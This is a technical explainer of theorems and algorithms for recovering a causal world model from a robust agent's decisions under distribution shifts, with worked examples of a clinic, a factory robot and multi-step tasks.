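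The observer can still recover the probability by comparing the two decisions on either side of a switch. For the switch at 0.488, these are the full treatment and the half dose. When both diseases are present, the full treatment is better by B = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The formula gives A = 0.2 × (1 − 1/0.488) = −0.21, so the full treatment is worse by 0.21 on average in the ward without X. It is worse by 0.3 for a healthy patient and equally good for one with Y alone, so 0.21/0.3 = 70% of the patients in that ward must be healthy and 30% must have Y, as before.

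In general, each decision's expected utility is a linear function of q, and an optimal agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility. Two straight lines cross at most once, so if one decision becomes better than another as q increases, it stays better. Richens and Everitt also prove that, in almost all environments, exactly one decision is best under any given intervention, so ties don't obscure the agent's choice.

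They use the point at which the agent abandons the reference's best decision, here 0.488. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* uses the point at which the agent finally adopts the target's best decision, 0.909. Either point works, since the utility table gives B for any pair of decisions. But the observer must record which decision replaced which, because combining the value of q from one switch with the utilities from another gives a wrong answer.

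### Direct causes in larger networks

With two variables, fixing one leaves the other free. The proof of Theorem 1 extends this to any number of variables with *leave-one-out interventions*, which fix every variable except one. The free variable then depends only on the values of its direct causes, so its probability in that ward is the entry the observer needs for the causal network.

Changing the fixed variables one at a time also reveals the graph, because holding the rest still separates direct causes from indirect ones.

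Suppose, for example, that some patients drank contaminated water (W), which raises the chance of X from 30% to 70%. The water affects Y only through X, and the doctor doesn't know which patients drank it. If a quarter of the patients drank it, 40% of all patients have X, so the clinic's earlier numbers still hold. Patients who drank the water have Y 65% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. But if the observer fixes X, the rate of Y is the same with or without the water, 30% when X is 0 and 80% when X is 1, so the graph has no arrow from W to Y.

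The observer then fixes Y at 0, leaves X free, and compares wards with and without contaminated water:

- In a ward where everyone drank the water, the doctor treats. The reference is a ward of healthy patients, and she switches at q = 0.952. This gives A = 0.02 and P(X=1) = 0.7.
- In a ward where nobody did, she withholds. The reference is a ward where everyone has both diseases, and she switches at q = 0.732. This gives A = −0.22 and P(X=1) = 0.3.

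Changing W changes the rate of X while everything else stays fixed, so W is a direct cause of X.

### Working back to remoter causes

The observer still needs to know how many patients drank the water, but can't learn this directly from a leave-one-out intervention. If the observer fixes both diseases, the water doesn't affect how well anyone fares, so the doctor has no reason to take it into account.

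Richens and Everitt therefore leave the variable in question free, along with the variables on a path from it to the utility. Here the observer fixes Y at 0 and leaves W and X free. This adds an unknown probability for W but none for X, because the observer has just measured how X depends on W.

The formula for p is the same as before, except that b₀ and b₁ are now the *expected* gains for each value of W. They are the two values of A found above: −0.22 without the water and 0.02 with it. The gain in the ward where only Y is fixed is −0.16, from the table of four measurements. So the proportion of patients who drank the water is

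p = (−0.16 + 0.22)/(0.02 + 0.22) = 0.06/0.24 = 0.25.

The observer had already used the indifference point of 0.789 to find that 40% of patients have X. Knowing how X depends on W, the observer can use the same indifference point to find that 25% of them drank contaminated water.

Leaving X free doesn't matter, because a variable's probability given its causes doesn't depend on what happens downstream. No variable on the path can cause W, since that would create a loop. The observer can still fix every variable off the path. These include every possible cause of W, so the observer can find W's direct causes by changing them one at a time.

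The proof of Theorem 1 repeats this step. The observer knows which variables directly affect the utility because they are the inputs to the utility function. Leave-one-out interventions give the probabilities and direct causes of those variables. The observer then moves back to those causes, then to their causes, and so on. At each stage, the observer has already found every probability between the new variable and the utility, so each measurement leaves one unknown. The process ends when there are no new causes to examine, without ever reaching the rash, which has no path to the utility.

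The restriction to "almost all" environments is necessary because the formula for p divides by b₁ − b₀, which is zero if changing W doesn't change the expected gain from treating. Richens and Everitt check at this point that b₀ and b₁ are almost never zero, but the formula requires them to differ from each other. The calculation still worked in the half-dose example, where one of them was zero. The paper's argument about polynomial equations also shows that b₀ and b₁ differ in almost all environments, so the theorem stands.

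### Variables with more than two values

So far each variable has had two values, so one probability determines the other. Suppose Y can be absent, mild or severe, and that in the ward without X these occur in 70%, 20% and 10% of patients. Treating gains −0.4 if Y is absent, 0.1 if it is mild and 0.5 if it is severe, so the expected gain is −0.21. But it would also be −0.21 if 38% of patients had mild Y and none had severe Y. One indifference point gives only one equation, which is not enough to determine the two unknown probabilities.

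Richens and Everitt solve this with a local intervention that leaves one chosen value of the variable alone and maps all the others to a single value, so that only two values remain. For example, the observer could describe a ward where every patient with severe Y has been cured and patients with mild Y have not. That leaves 20% of patients with mild Y and 80% without Y, and an expected gain of 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.30. The only unknown is the proportion with mild Y, which is (−0.30 + 0.4)/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. Another ward, where mild cases are cured and severe ones are not, gives the proportion with severe Y.

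Remapping and hiding information from the agent are the only parts of the proof that need interventions other than forcing variables to constants and mixing the results. If every variable has two values, remapping changes nothing and the observer can skip it.

### Variables that matter only through the decision

Working back from the utility's direct causes misses variables like the fever, which matters only because the doctor uses it to decide. If the observer fixed both diseases and hid the fever from the doctor, b₀ and b₁ would be equal, and the formula would fail.

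The observer instead shows the doctor whether each patient has a fever, hides all other information from her, and records her decisions for patients with a fever. Suppose 90% of patients with X have a fever. The target intervention gives every patient both diseases and lets the usual mechanism determine whether they have a fever. The reference gives every patient a fever but neither disease.

In the mixed ward, the doctor meets a patient with a fever and has to consider which group the patient came from. Of all the patients in the ward, a proportion 0.9q have a fever and both diseases, and a proportion 1 − q have a fever and neither disease. She is indifferent when the benefit to feverish patients with both diseases equals the harm to the healthy ones:

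0.9q × 0.6 = (1 − q) × 0.4

This gives q = 0.426. The observer, who doesn't know the 0.9, uses the earlier formula with B = −0.4 and gets A = −0.4 × (1 − 1/0.426) = 0.54. Here A is the gain from treating each patient with both diseases, 0.6, multiplied by the proportion of them who have a fever. Dividing 0.54 by 0.6 gives that proportion, 90%. Repeating the procedure with patients who don't have X shows how common fever is without it, and comparing the two proportions shows whether X causes the fever.

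If the doctor sees only a thermometer reading, the observer starts with the reading and works back to the fever. The general procedure is the same as before, except that it starts from what the agent observes instead of the direct causes of the utility.

The variable that stays visible must not affect the utility directly. If it did, its value alone might determine the decision, as a positive test for Y would, and there would be no suitable reference. The observer can hide any variable that directly affects the utility and use the earlier method.

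Richens and Everitt count hiding information as a local intervention. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* disputes this because a local intervention changes a variable's value, whereas hiding the variable removes an arrow into the decision. Setting the variable to a constant doesn't always have the same effect as hiding it. If fever also dehydrated patients, preventing every fever would hide who would have had one, but it would also reduce dehydration, which might change whether treatment was worthwhile. The observer therefore has to know what information the agent uses and be able to withhold it without changing anything else. This is often easy if the agent is a program that reads its inputs from a file, but much harder if it is a doctor who can see her patient sweating.

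## Imperfect agents and the cost of querying them

An optimal doctor changes her decision exactly at her indifference point, but a doctor who makes small mistakes may change it a little early or late. The observer sees only where she changes it, and so calculates a probability that is somewhat wrong, though Theorem 2 bounds the error.

### How far the switch can move

When the observer mixes do(X = 0) with a reference ward where everyone has both diseases, the doctor's indifference point is 0.706. Close to that point the two decisions are almost equally good, so the doctor loses little by choosing the worse one.

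If the doctor's regret is never more than δ, she can choose the worse decision only in wards where the two decisions' expected utilities differ by at most δ. For δ = 0.05, those are the wards with q between 0.647 and 0.765. She must treat below that range and withhold treatment above it, but inside it she may do either.

To get the general rule, write q* for the true indifference point. The gain in a mixed ward, qA + (1 − q)B, is the same as B(1 − q/q*). Let Δ be the size of B, which is the gap in utility between the two decisions under the reference intervention (0.6 in this example). The gain is no larger than δ exactly when q lies within

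q*(1 ± δ/Δ).

Richens and Everitt derive this range, cutting it off at 0 and 1, since q is a proportion.

### From a switch to an interval

The observer doesn't know q*, only the value of q at which the doctor switched. Call it s. At s the two decisions differ by at most δ, so

−δ ≤ sA + (1 − s)B ≤ δ.

Dividing by s shows that A is within δ/s of the usual estimate, B(1 − 1/s). The bound appears in this form in the LessWrong post *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*. Dividing δ/s by the difference between b₀ and b₁ gives the margin of error for the probability itself.

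Suppose the doctor happens to switch at the true indifference points, 0.706 and 0.435. The observer's best estimates are then exactly right, but the observer can't know that, and has to allow for every value the regret bound permits:

| Regret bound δ | Target | Margin on A | Interval for P(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | do(X = 0) | 0.071 | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| 0.05 | do(X = 1) | 0.115 | 0.51 to 1 |
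| 0.10 | do(X = 0) | 0.142 | 0.02 to 0.58 |
| 0.10 | do(X = 1) | 0.230 | 0.23 to 1 |

The true values are 0.3 and 0.8. These intervals are wide for an agent whose performance sounds good on a utility scale from 0 to 1.

The doctor may also switch somewhere else in the permitted range. If she has δ = 0.05 and stops treating at 0.647, the observer estimates that 15% of patients without X have Y, with an interval from 0 to 30%. The interval still contains the true value, but only as an endpoint.

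For small δ, Richens and Everitt show that the error in A is at most about δ(1 + |A|/Δ), where |A| is the size of A. Halving the doctor's regret roughly halves this bound. The choice of reference, which made no difference with an optimal doctor, now matters because it determines the gap Δ. With a reference ward where every patient has Y alone, Δ is only 0.1, and the margin on P(Y=1) under do(X = 0) grows from 0.14 to 0.35. The observer should pick the reference with the largest gap, though no reference can bring the margin on A below δ.

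### When to draw an arrow

If the doctor is imperfect, her mistakes may make the rate of Y appear to change when X changes. Richens and Everitt draw the arrow from X to Y only if the two intervals for the rate of Y do not overlap. At δ = 0.05, one interval ends at 0.44 and the other begins at 0.51, so the observer concludes that X causes Y. At δ = 0.10, the intervals overlap, so the observer leaves the arrow out.

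The rule never adds a false arrow. If X had no effect on Y, the rate of Y would be the same in both wards. Each interval contains the true rate, so the two intervals would overlap. But an overlap doesn't prove that X has no effect on Y. An arrow may be missing because there is no causal link or because the doctor isn't good enough to reveal it.

Richens and Everitt describe the missing arrows as weak causal relations, but they are weak only relative to the regret. If X raised the rate of Y from 30% to 70% instead of 80%, the observer would miss the arrow at δ = 0.05, even though X would more than double the risk. The observer could miss even the original arrow at that δ, because a doctor who switched late in both series of wards would produce overlapping intervals. δ must be below about 0.031 for the observer to find the original arrow wherever in the permitted range she switches.

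The guarantee against false arrows also depends on having the right δ. The doctor's colleague, for example, believes that Y causes X. An observer who measured her switching points would calculate that 16% of patients have X when Y is prevented, and 64% when everyone has Y. With δ = 0.05, the interval for the first figure would end below 0.29 and the interval for the second would begin above 0.43, so the observer would add a false arrow from Y to X. The assumed δ is too small, because the colleague's regret is almost 0.1 in some of these wards. Intervals based on her real regret overlap.

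Repeating the measurements with other references would not reveal her error, because her decisions are all consistent with one causal model, though not the true one. The observer needs independent evidence of how well an agent performs before using the rule, for example from scoring its decisions in real wards.

### Which agents the bound covers

*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* lists three conditions that the proof of Theorem 2 seems to assume without stating. The conditions are that the agent does not randomize, that its regret is at most δ for every possible observation, not just on average, and that its switching points are the optimal ones slightly shifted.

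The first condition matters most. In a ward where nobody has X, treating loses 0.25 on average. A doctor who treated a random fifth of the patients there would have a regret of 0.05. She would be mixing her decisions far from her indifference point, so she would have no single point at which she switches between treating and not treating.

For such an agent, the observer can record whichever decision she makes more often. If she makes the worse decision more than half the time, she loses more than half the gap between the two, so the gap must be less than 2δ. The intervals are then valid with 2δ in place of δ, but they are wider. At δ = 0.05, they become the wider intervals in the table, and the observer can no longer infer the arrow.

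The other two conditions are not needed, at least with two decisions. Suppose the doctor can see who has a fever. Her total regret is her loss on feverish patients plus her loss on the rest, each weighted by how common those patients are. Neither part can be negative, so if the total is at most δ, each part is too. The procedure measures exactly these weighted losses. The third condition is unnecessary because a doctor who switched decisions several times as q rose would do so only inside the permitted range. The fraction of draws in which she treated would still fall in that range, and so would any single switch the observer found.

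A stricter requirement is that δ must cap the doctor's regret in every ward. A doctor who does very well on average might do badly in the few wards used to measure one probability, and that probability could then be far outside its interval. For agents that pursue goals, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case bound with an average one and allows randomized choices. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reports an experiment in which an agent that failed some goals completely still yielded a model whose average error fell as the goals grew longer.

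### Errors grow with distance from the utility

The margin for a probability is the margin on A divided by how much the variable changes the expected gain. A remote cause changes the expected gain less because it acts only by changing the probabilities of the variables after it.

Suppose a chain of causes leads to the utility, and each one changes the probability of the next by 0.5. Each step back along the chain halves the difference a variable makes to the utility. If the margin on A stays the same, an error of 0.05 in the probability of the last variable becomes 0.10 for its cause and 0.20 for the cause before that. Two more steps back, the error would be 0.80, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

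The clinic's contaminated water shows how quickly this happens. When Y is prevented, having X changes the gain from treating by 0.6. Drinking the water changes the rate of X by 0.4, so it changes the expected gain by only 0.24. In the ward where only Y is fixed, A = −0.16, and the margin on A at δ = 0.05 is 0.063. This translates to a margin of 0.11 around the true value of 0.4 for the proportion of patients with X, and 0.26 around the true value of 0.25 for the proportion who drank the water. The observer therefore learns only that between none and about half of the patients drank it.

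Even that is optimistic, because it treats the 0.24 as known. The observer calculated it from two earlier measurements, −0.22 and 0.02, each with its own margin of error. Allowing for both margins, the real difference could be as small as 0.12.

Richens and Everitt prove the linear bound in Theorem 2 by working back along the chain. They show that if the errors in the probabilities already found are proportional to δ, so is the error in the next one. The constant of proportionality can grow at each step, so a bound linear in δ may still allow large errors in a deep network. An observer should trust the recovered probabilities most for the variables that directly affect the utility.

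### How many queries the procedure takes

Levine lists recovering world models from behaviour among the open problems in AI safety and notes that the procedure relies on unlimited exact queries. Richens and Everitt do not count the queries, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate.

Suppose there are N variables with two values each, all of which directly affect the utility. Each has 2^(N−1) leave-one-out interventions, one for every way of fixing the others, so the procedure takes

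N × 2^(N−1)

indifference points. For the clinic's two diseases that is four, as in the earlier table of measurements. For ten diseases it is 5,120.

The number of queries needed to find each indifference point depends on the search method. In bisection, the observer first tries q = 0.5. If the doctor makes the reference's best decision there, the switch must be at a higher q, so the observer tries 0.75 next and keeps halving the range. After seven queries the range is less than 0.01 wide.

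Richens and Everitt's random sampling needs more queries. The standard error of a proportion estimated from n draws is √(q*(1 − q*)/n), which is largest when q* is 0.5. Reducing it to 0.01 therefore takes up to 2,500 queries.

| Variables | Indifference points | Queries by bisection | Queries by random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 28 | up to 10,000 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 35,840 | up to 12.8 million |

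One advantage of random sampling is that a single careless answer changes a count of 2,500 by only one, whereas it can send a bisection into the wrong half of the range for good. Bisection still needs far fewer queries, even if the observer asks each question three times and takes the majority answer, for a total of 21.

The number of indifference points is a bigger problem than the number of queries each one takes, since it more than doubles with every extra variable. With an optimal agent, the observer can skip most of them. In almost all environments, changing a direct cause changes the probability of its effect whatever values the other variables take. So the observer can measure each disease's probability once with the other nine fixed at some starting values, and again after changing each of the nine in turn. That takes 100 indifference points and reveals the whole graph. If no disease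 has more than two direct causes, at most ten more measurements give the remaining probabilities, for a total of at most 770 queries by bisection.

This shortcut is less reliable with an imperfect agent. A cause might have a strong effect in some circumstances but a weak one at the observer's starting values, so the intervals there would overlap and hide it. To find it, the observer would have to try other starting values, and in the worst case all of them.

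A small error in locating a switch can cause a larger error in the estimated probability. In the clinic, an error of 0.01 in q changes the estimate of P(Y=1) by about 0.02 under do(X = 0) and 0.05 under do(X = 1). More queries would reduce this error, but not the error due to regret. With δ = 0.05, the doctor's switch under do(X = 0) can be anywhere in a range 0.12 wide, and more queries only show more precisely where in that range it is.

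### A simulation with 1,000 environments

The bounds describe the worst case. To see what happens more typically, Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 environments. Each had two hidden binary variables, like the clinic's diseases, and a choice between two decisions. The joint probabilities, utilities and direction of the arrow were random.

They measured regret relative to the gap in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. In the clinic this gap is 0.058, so a normalized bound of 30% would mean a δ of 0.017. With a 30% bound, the procedure recovered the correct graph in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing the direction of the arrow. The error rate appeared to grow less than proportionally with regret.

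The result is less encouraging than it looks, because the simulated agent's mistakes were symmetric. Richens and Everitt calculated the optimal decision in each shifted environment, and if the other decision was also within the regret bound, they had the agent choose between the two at random. The range in which this happens is centred on the true indifference point, so the mistakes on one side cancel those on the other.

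In the clinic with δ = 0.05, such an agent would always treat when q was below 0.647 and would treat half the time between 0.647 and 0.765. Overall it would treat in 70.6% of draws, which is exactly right. The errors cancel unless the range is cut off at 1, which happens if the two decisions are within δ of each other under the target intervention itself. A real doctor is more likely to lean one way, such as being too reluctant to treat. If she always withheld treatment between 0.647 and 0.765, her regret would stay within the same bound, but the observer would estimate 15% instead of 30%.

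The simulation also does not test the rule about overlapping intervals. The algorithm as printed draws an arrow from X to Y unless two estimates are exactly equal. Estimates from random sampling almost never are, so the program that produced the results presumably used a looser comparison. With either comparison, the program could return a wrong arrow where the cautious rule would have returned none, so the 10% of incorrect graphs do not contradict Theorem 2. Every environment contained an arrow, so the procedure never had to identify unrelated variables.

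In the simulation, the observer knew the utility function exactly, and the agent made decisions using the true causal model, with random mistakes added. The 90% therefore measures how well the algorithm recovers a causal model that the agent is known to use. No agent in the experiment was trained, so the figure doesn't indicate how often a trained system would keep its regret within 30%, or what kind of mistakes it would make.

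## Agents whose actions change their environment

The doctor's treatment changed how well patients fared, but not whether they had a disease. Many decisions do change the environment. A self-driving car that changes lanes alters the traffic around it, and the traffic affects when the car arrives. Richens and Everitt exclude such mediated tasks from their theorems, and with them most control problems. These include Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where each action influences the state that determines later rewards. *Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* calls the restriction "pretty major".

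*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model even in mediated tasks, where their actions change the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan set out a recovery algorithm, LearnCID, and its assumptions in a workshop paper earlier that year, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. The main new assumption is that the observer already knows what the agent's decision directly affects, and how strongly.

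### Two unknowns and one equation

Suppose a robot decides each morning whether to run a machine fast or slow. Running it fast usually makes the machine hot, and a hot machine is more likely to develop a fault. The robot can't check the temperature before it decides. As illustrative numbers:

- The machine gets hot 90% of the time when it runs fast and 20% of the time when it runs slow.
- A hot machine develops a fault 60% of the time, and a cool one 10% of the time.
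- Running fast has utility 1 without a fault and 0 with one. Running slow has utility 0.6 without a fault and 0.4 with one.

The fault rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 55% at the fast speed and 20% at the slow speed. The expected utility is 0.45 at the fast speed and 0.56 at the slow speed, so the gain from running fast is −0.11 and the robot runs the machine slow.

An observer who used the clinic's procedure would mix ordinary days with reference days on which no faults occur. The robot would switch from fast to slow at q = 0.784, and the observer would correctly calculate that A = −0.11. But the observer would then get the fault rate wrong. Running fast gains 0.4 if there is no fault and loses 0.4 if there is one, so the formula gives a fault rate of (−0.11 − 0.4)/(−0.4 − 0.4) = 64%, which is higher than the true rate at either speed.

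The formula assumes that there is only one fault rate. Here there are two, f for fast and s for slow, and the robot's choice depends on both:

A = (1 − f) − (0.6 − 0.2s) = −0.11, so f − 0.2s = 0.51.

The true rates, 0.55 and 0.20, satisfy this equation, but so do 0.60 and 0.45.

### Cutting the decision off from its effects

The observer can still find out how heat affects faults by fixing the temperature. If a cooling system keeps the machine cool whatever its speed, then the speed no longer affects the fault rate. There is one unknown again, and the clinic's formula works:

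| Target | Best speed | Reference | B | Indifference point q | A | Recovered fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| machine always cool | fast | always a fault | −0.4 | 0.556 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| machine always hot | slow | never a fault | 0.4 | 0.833 | −0.08 | 0.6 |

The fault rate changes with the temperature, so heat causes faults.

This doesn't work for the temperature itself, because fixing the temperature removes the effect that the observer wants to measure. Write h for the chance that the machine gets hot at the fast speed, and k for the chance at the slow speed. Using the fault rates just recovered, the gain from running fast is 0.32 − 0.5h + 0.1k. Since the gain is −0.11,

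0.5h − 0.1k = 0.43.

The true values are h = 0.9 and k = 0.2, but h = 0.94 and k = 0.4 also fit. Other local interventions don't help. Flipping the temperature, so that hot machines become cool and cool ones hot, gives a gain of −0.08 + 0.5h − 0.1k, which contains the same combination of h and k. The gain from flipping the faults contains it too. A third speed would add one more comparison but also one more unknown.

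An agent's choices reveal only differences in expected utility between its options. Replacing 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.94 and 0.4 lowers the expected utility of both speeds by 0.02, so it never changes which speed is better. A robot whose model wrongly contained 0.94 and 0.4 would therefore have zero regret under every mixture of local interventions. Without a further assumption, the conclusion that robust agents must have learned a causal model can't extend to the direct effects of their own actions.

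### How LearnCID works

LearnCID requires an optimal agent and most of the conditions from the unmediated case. Ceriscioli and Mohan also assume *faithfulness*, which rules out causal effects that cancel each other exactly. They assume a single decision that directly affects a single utility.

The observer must also know what the agent sees before deciding and which variables the decision directly changes. For each of those variables, the observer must know the other direct causes and the full table of probabilities. In an unmediated task, the decision directly changes no relevant variables, so no such tables are needed.

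The algorithm then works back from the utility to recover the rest of the model, much as in the unmediated case. It starts with the variables that directly affect the utility but aren't directly changed by the decision. At each variable, the observer uses the probabilities already known along one path to the utility to calculate the expected gain for each of the variable's values. The observer then uses the agent's indifference point to solve for the unknown probability.

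The output is the causal graph and a probability table for every variable except those that the decision directly changes.

Calculating the expected gains needs care when the path passes through one of the decision's direct effects. Suppose that a slow machine gets hot on 50% of warm days and 10% of cool days, while a fast one gets hot on 90% of days whatever the weather. The observer wants to know how common warm days are. Running fast has an expected utility of 0.45 in any weather, and running slow has 0.57 on cool days and 0.53 on warm ones. The gains from running fast are therefore −0.12 and −0.08, and the proportion of warm days is

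(−0.11 + 0.12)/(−0.08 + 0.12) = 0.25.

The formula printed in the workshop paper multiplies the difference in utility by a single set of path probabilities, but it should weight each option's utility by that option's own probabilities. An observer who used the slow speed's probabilities for both speeds would get gains of 0.28 and 0.12, and would calculate that 244% of days are warm.

The observer can avoid this calculation by measuring the two gains instead. If every day is warm, the robot switches at q = 0.833, so the gain is −0.08. If every day is cool, it switches at 0.769, so the gain is −0.12. The observer can work out the proportion of warm days from these and the original −0.11, without knowing how speed affects temperature. At least in this example, LearnCID assumes more than is necessary, because the observer can recover the other variables without being told the decision's direct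 effects and needs those only to complete the model.

Measuring the gains also lets the observer check the tables they supplied. If the observer wrongly believed that a slow machine gets hot on 40% of warm days, they would predict a gain of −0.09 for warm days but measure −0.08, and so could detect the mistake. If they relied on the prediction alone, they would get 33% warm days instead of 25%.

### Entering what the observer already knows

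The observer can also give LearnCID a list of known arrows and a set of variables whose direct causes are all known. For a variable in that set, the observer only needs to measure its probability for each combination of its causes' values, with all other variables held at arbitrary values.

Knowing a variable's causes can greatly reduce the number of indifference points needed. For one of ten two-valued variables, trying every setting of the other nine requires 512 points, but four are enough if the variable has two known causes.

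Ceriscioli and Mohan's running-time estimate implies on the order of n²bⁿN queries without prior knowledge, where n is the number of variables, b is the largest number of values a variable can take, and N is the number of queries used to find one indifference point. For ten two-valued variables and 2,500 queries per point, this comes to about 256 million.

### Actions that are only a means to an end

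Finally, LearnCID assumes that no decision is best for every fixed combination of values of the variables that directly affect the utility. This assumption is equivalent to domain dependence in unmediated tasks but stricter in mediated tasks, where it excludes a common type of problem.

Ceriscioli and Mohan use the example of a smart sprinkler to introduce mediated tasks. The controller observes the month, which affects the chance of rain. It scores well if the lawn is wet but loses points for using water. Once the state of the lawn is fixed, running the sprinkler has no benefit, so leaving it off is best whether the lawn is wet or dry. The example therefore violates the assumption, even though the best decision depends on the weather. The assumption also fails whenever an action is penalized and its only benefit comes from changing the environment, as in many control problems.

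The observer can often solve this by choosing a reference that leaves the action's effects in place. Suppose a wet lawn adds 1 to utility, watering reduces utility by 0.3, and the lawn is wet if it rains or the sprinkler runs. The gain from watering is 0.7 − r if it rains on a proportion r of days, and −0.3 if it always rains. The observer mixes ordinary July days with days when it always rains, and finds that the controller switches when July days make up a proportion q = 0.375 of the mixture. The gain in July is therefore −0.3 × (1 − 1/0.375) = 0.5, so it rains on 20% of July days. LearnCID as written would not find this reference, because it searches only for interventions that fix everything the utility depends on.

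### Worked examples and imperfect agents

The workshop papers demonstrate the algorithm by calculation on small diagrams, not by querying trained agents. In the single-agent example, the decision affects a variable B, and the agent scores 1 if its decision matches another variable, A. The observer knows how the decision affects B but not whether B affects A. With B fixed at 0, an optimal agent switches its decision at q = 5/7, and the observer calculates from this that A is 0 with probability 0.7. With B fixed at 1, that probability is 0.1, so B causes A.

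*Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an earlier version of this example, in which the utility is 1 only if the decision and the variable are both 1. Choosing 1 would then never be worse than choosing 0, so an observer could learn nothing from the agent's choices. Only the later version's definition, which rewards any match between the decision and the variable, fits the calculation.

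Both workshop papers assume an optimal agent and leave bounded regret to future work. The NeurIPS paper also describes its algorithm as querying optimal policies. As of May 2026, Ceriscioli listed no follow-up paper on bounded regret.

The interval argument used for an imperfect doctor still applies to a single measurement, but mediation can make the intervals very wide. In the factory, warm weather changes the gain from running fast by only 0.04, because the fast machine usually overheats anyway. With δ = 0.01 and a switch at 0.784, the margin on A is 0.013, which gives a margin of 0.32 on the proportion of warm days. Even an observer who knows the gains on warm and cool days exactly learns only that this proportion is between 0 and 57%.

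### Learning about one agent's task from another

Several agents often act in the same environment. Suppose a second robot in the factory decides whether to inspect the machine. Inspecting reduces its reward by 0.3 but adds 1 if there is a fault. If this robot can see the temperature, it should inspect a hot machine, which has a 60% chance of a fault, but not a cool one. An observer can work this out from the first robot's choices of speed, without seeing the second robot act.

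Ceriscioli and Mohan give two ways to apply LearnCID when there are several decisions. Both use an optimal policy oracle for one *primary* agent and treat the other agents' decisions as ordinary environment variables. If the observer knows what each of the other agents can see, the observer assigns each a policy that responds to all of it. Otherwise, the other agents must follow fixed policies that respond to everything they can see, and the observer recovers these policies along with the rest of the model. Once the model is complete, the observer can calculate good decisions for the other agents under any shift.

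In the worked example, two agents share a utility function, and one of them sees a variable Z before acting. Ceriscioli and Mohan infer from the other agent's choices that Z is irrelevant to the task, so the agent that sees Z can ignore it.

One robust agent is therefore enough under fairly strict conditions. The observer must know the direct effects of the primary agent's decision. Every variable that matters to the other agents must also be an ancestor of the primary agent's utility, because the observer can't learn about any other variable from the primary agent's choices. The other agents' policies must stay fixed while the observer varies the environment. If the inspecting robot also learned of each shift and changed its behaviour in response, the observer would be measuring a different environment each time.

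When the agents have different goals, one agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so a complete causal model may not determine a single best policy for each agent. The worked example avoids this problem because its agents share a utility function.

### Repeated decisions and hidden states

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) models an agent that acts repeatedly and sees only part of the environment's state. Each action affects the next state, and the agent receives a reward at each step. Ceriscioli and Mohan apply LearnCID to a POMDP by considering two consecutive steps. They treat the earlier action as an ordinary variable, ignore the earlier reward, and query the agent about the later action.

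This makes it possible to recover effects that are invisible in a single decision. Suppose that the machine heats up overnight, so that its temperature today depends on how fast it ran yesterday, with the same probabilities as before. Today's speed now affects only tomorrow's temperature. If the machine ran fast yesterday, today's fault rate is 55% at either speed, and running fast today has a gain of −0.04. The gain would be 0.32 for a cool machine and −0.08 for a hot one, so the chance that the machine is hot is

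(−0.04 − 0.32)/(−0.08 − 0.32) = 0.9.

If it ran slow yesterday, the gain is 0.24 and the chance is 0.2. The observer has now recovered each of the two probabilities, which no amount of mixing could separate before.

For this to work, the state must consist of finitely many discrete variables, the reward must depend directly on the action, and the observer must know any effects an action has within the same step. The probabilities must also stay the same over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a farm where irrigation makes the soil wetter in the dry season but has no effect in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated. An observer who studied two rainy days would wrongly conclude that irrigation never affects moisture. Adding the date to the state solves this, but the agent must then be able to handle interventions on the date.

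A more serious limitation is that the algorithm keeps only the later step's reward, so the agent it queries must maximize that reward alone. An optimal agent in a POMDP usually maximizes its total reward over time. If the robot also counted tomorrow's reward, running slow today would be worth an extra 0.31, because the cooler machine could safely run fast tomorrow. After running fast yesterday, the robot would switch at q = 0.205 instead of 0.909, and an observer who assumed it counted only today's reward would calculate an impossible probability of 4.7. The method therefore suits agents that look one step ahead, or the final step of a task that ends at a known time.

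### Causal discovery with agents

Researchers usually discover causes by analysing data from the system they are studying. Ceriscioli (2026), in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, proposes using robust agents as another source of evidence. He argues that what an observer can identify depends on the kind of task, how well the agent performs, the type of causal model used and what the observer already knows. The results so far illustrate this:

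| Task | Agent | What the observer knows beyond the variables and utility | What the observer can identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmediated | optimal | nothing | the graph and probabilities for all ancestors of the utility |
| Unmediated | bounded regret | the bound | intervals for the probabilities, and a graph that may lack weak arrows |
| Mediated | optimal | the decision's direct effects | the rest of the model |
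| Mediated (the robot, with temperature responding at once) | optimal | nothing | how heat affects faults, but only one combination of the two overheating probabilities |
| Two-step | optimal for the later reward | effects within a step | links within and between steps, including the earlier action's effects |

Ceriscioli also wants to recover the causal beliefs of agents that are not optimal. An observer could then learn, for instance, what parts of the environment an agent considers safe to manipulate, which might help limit power-seeking behaviour.

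The method is not yet practical. In the AIhub interview *Causal models for decision systems* (2026), Ceriscioli says that the existing algorithm is mainly part of a proof and that no scalable version exists. He hopes eventually to extract a causal model from one trained agent, such as a rover, and use it to speed up the training of another agent in the same environment, such as a drone.

He expects progress to come from agents that keep track of what might have changed. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) describe an agent that isn't told which shift has occurred. It keeps a probability for every combination of state and shift, and updates these probabilities after each observation. They prove that the value of the best plan, as a function of these probabilities, remains piecewise linear and convex, which standard planning methods rely on.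 The paper is about planning, so it doesn't extend the recovery theorem, but it shows that an agent may be unable to identify a shift even with unlimited data. For example, if a fair coin starts landing heads three quarters of the time, someone may be turning half of the tails into heads, or turning all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails.

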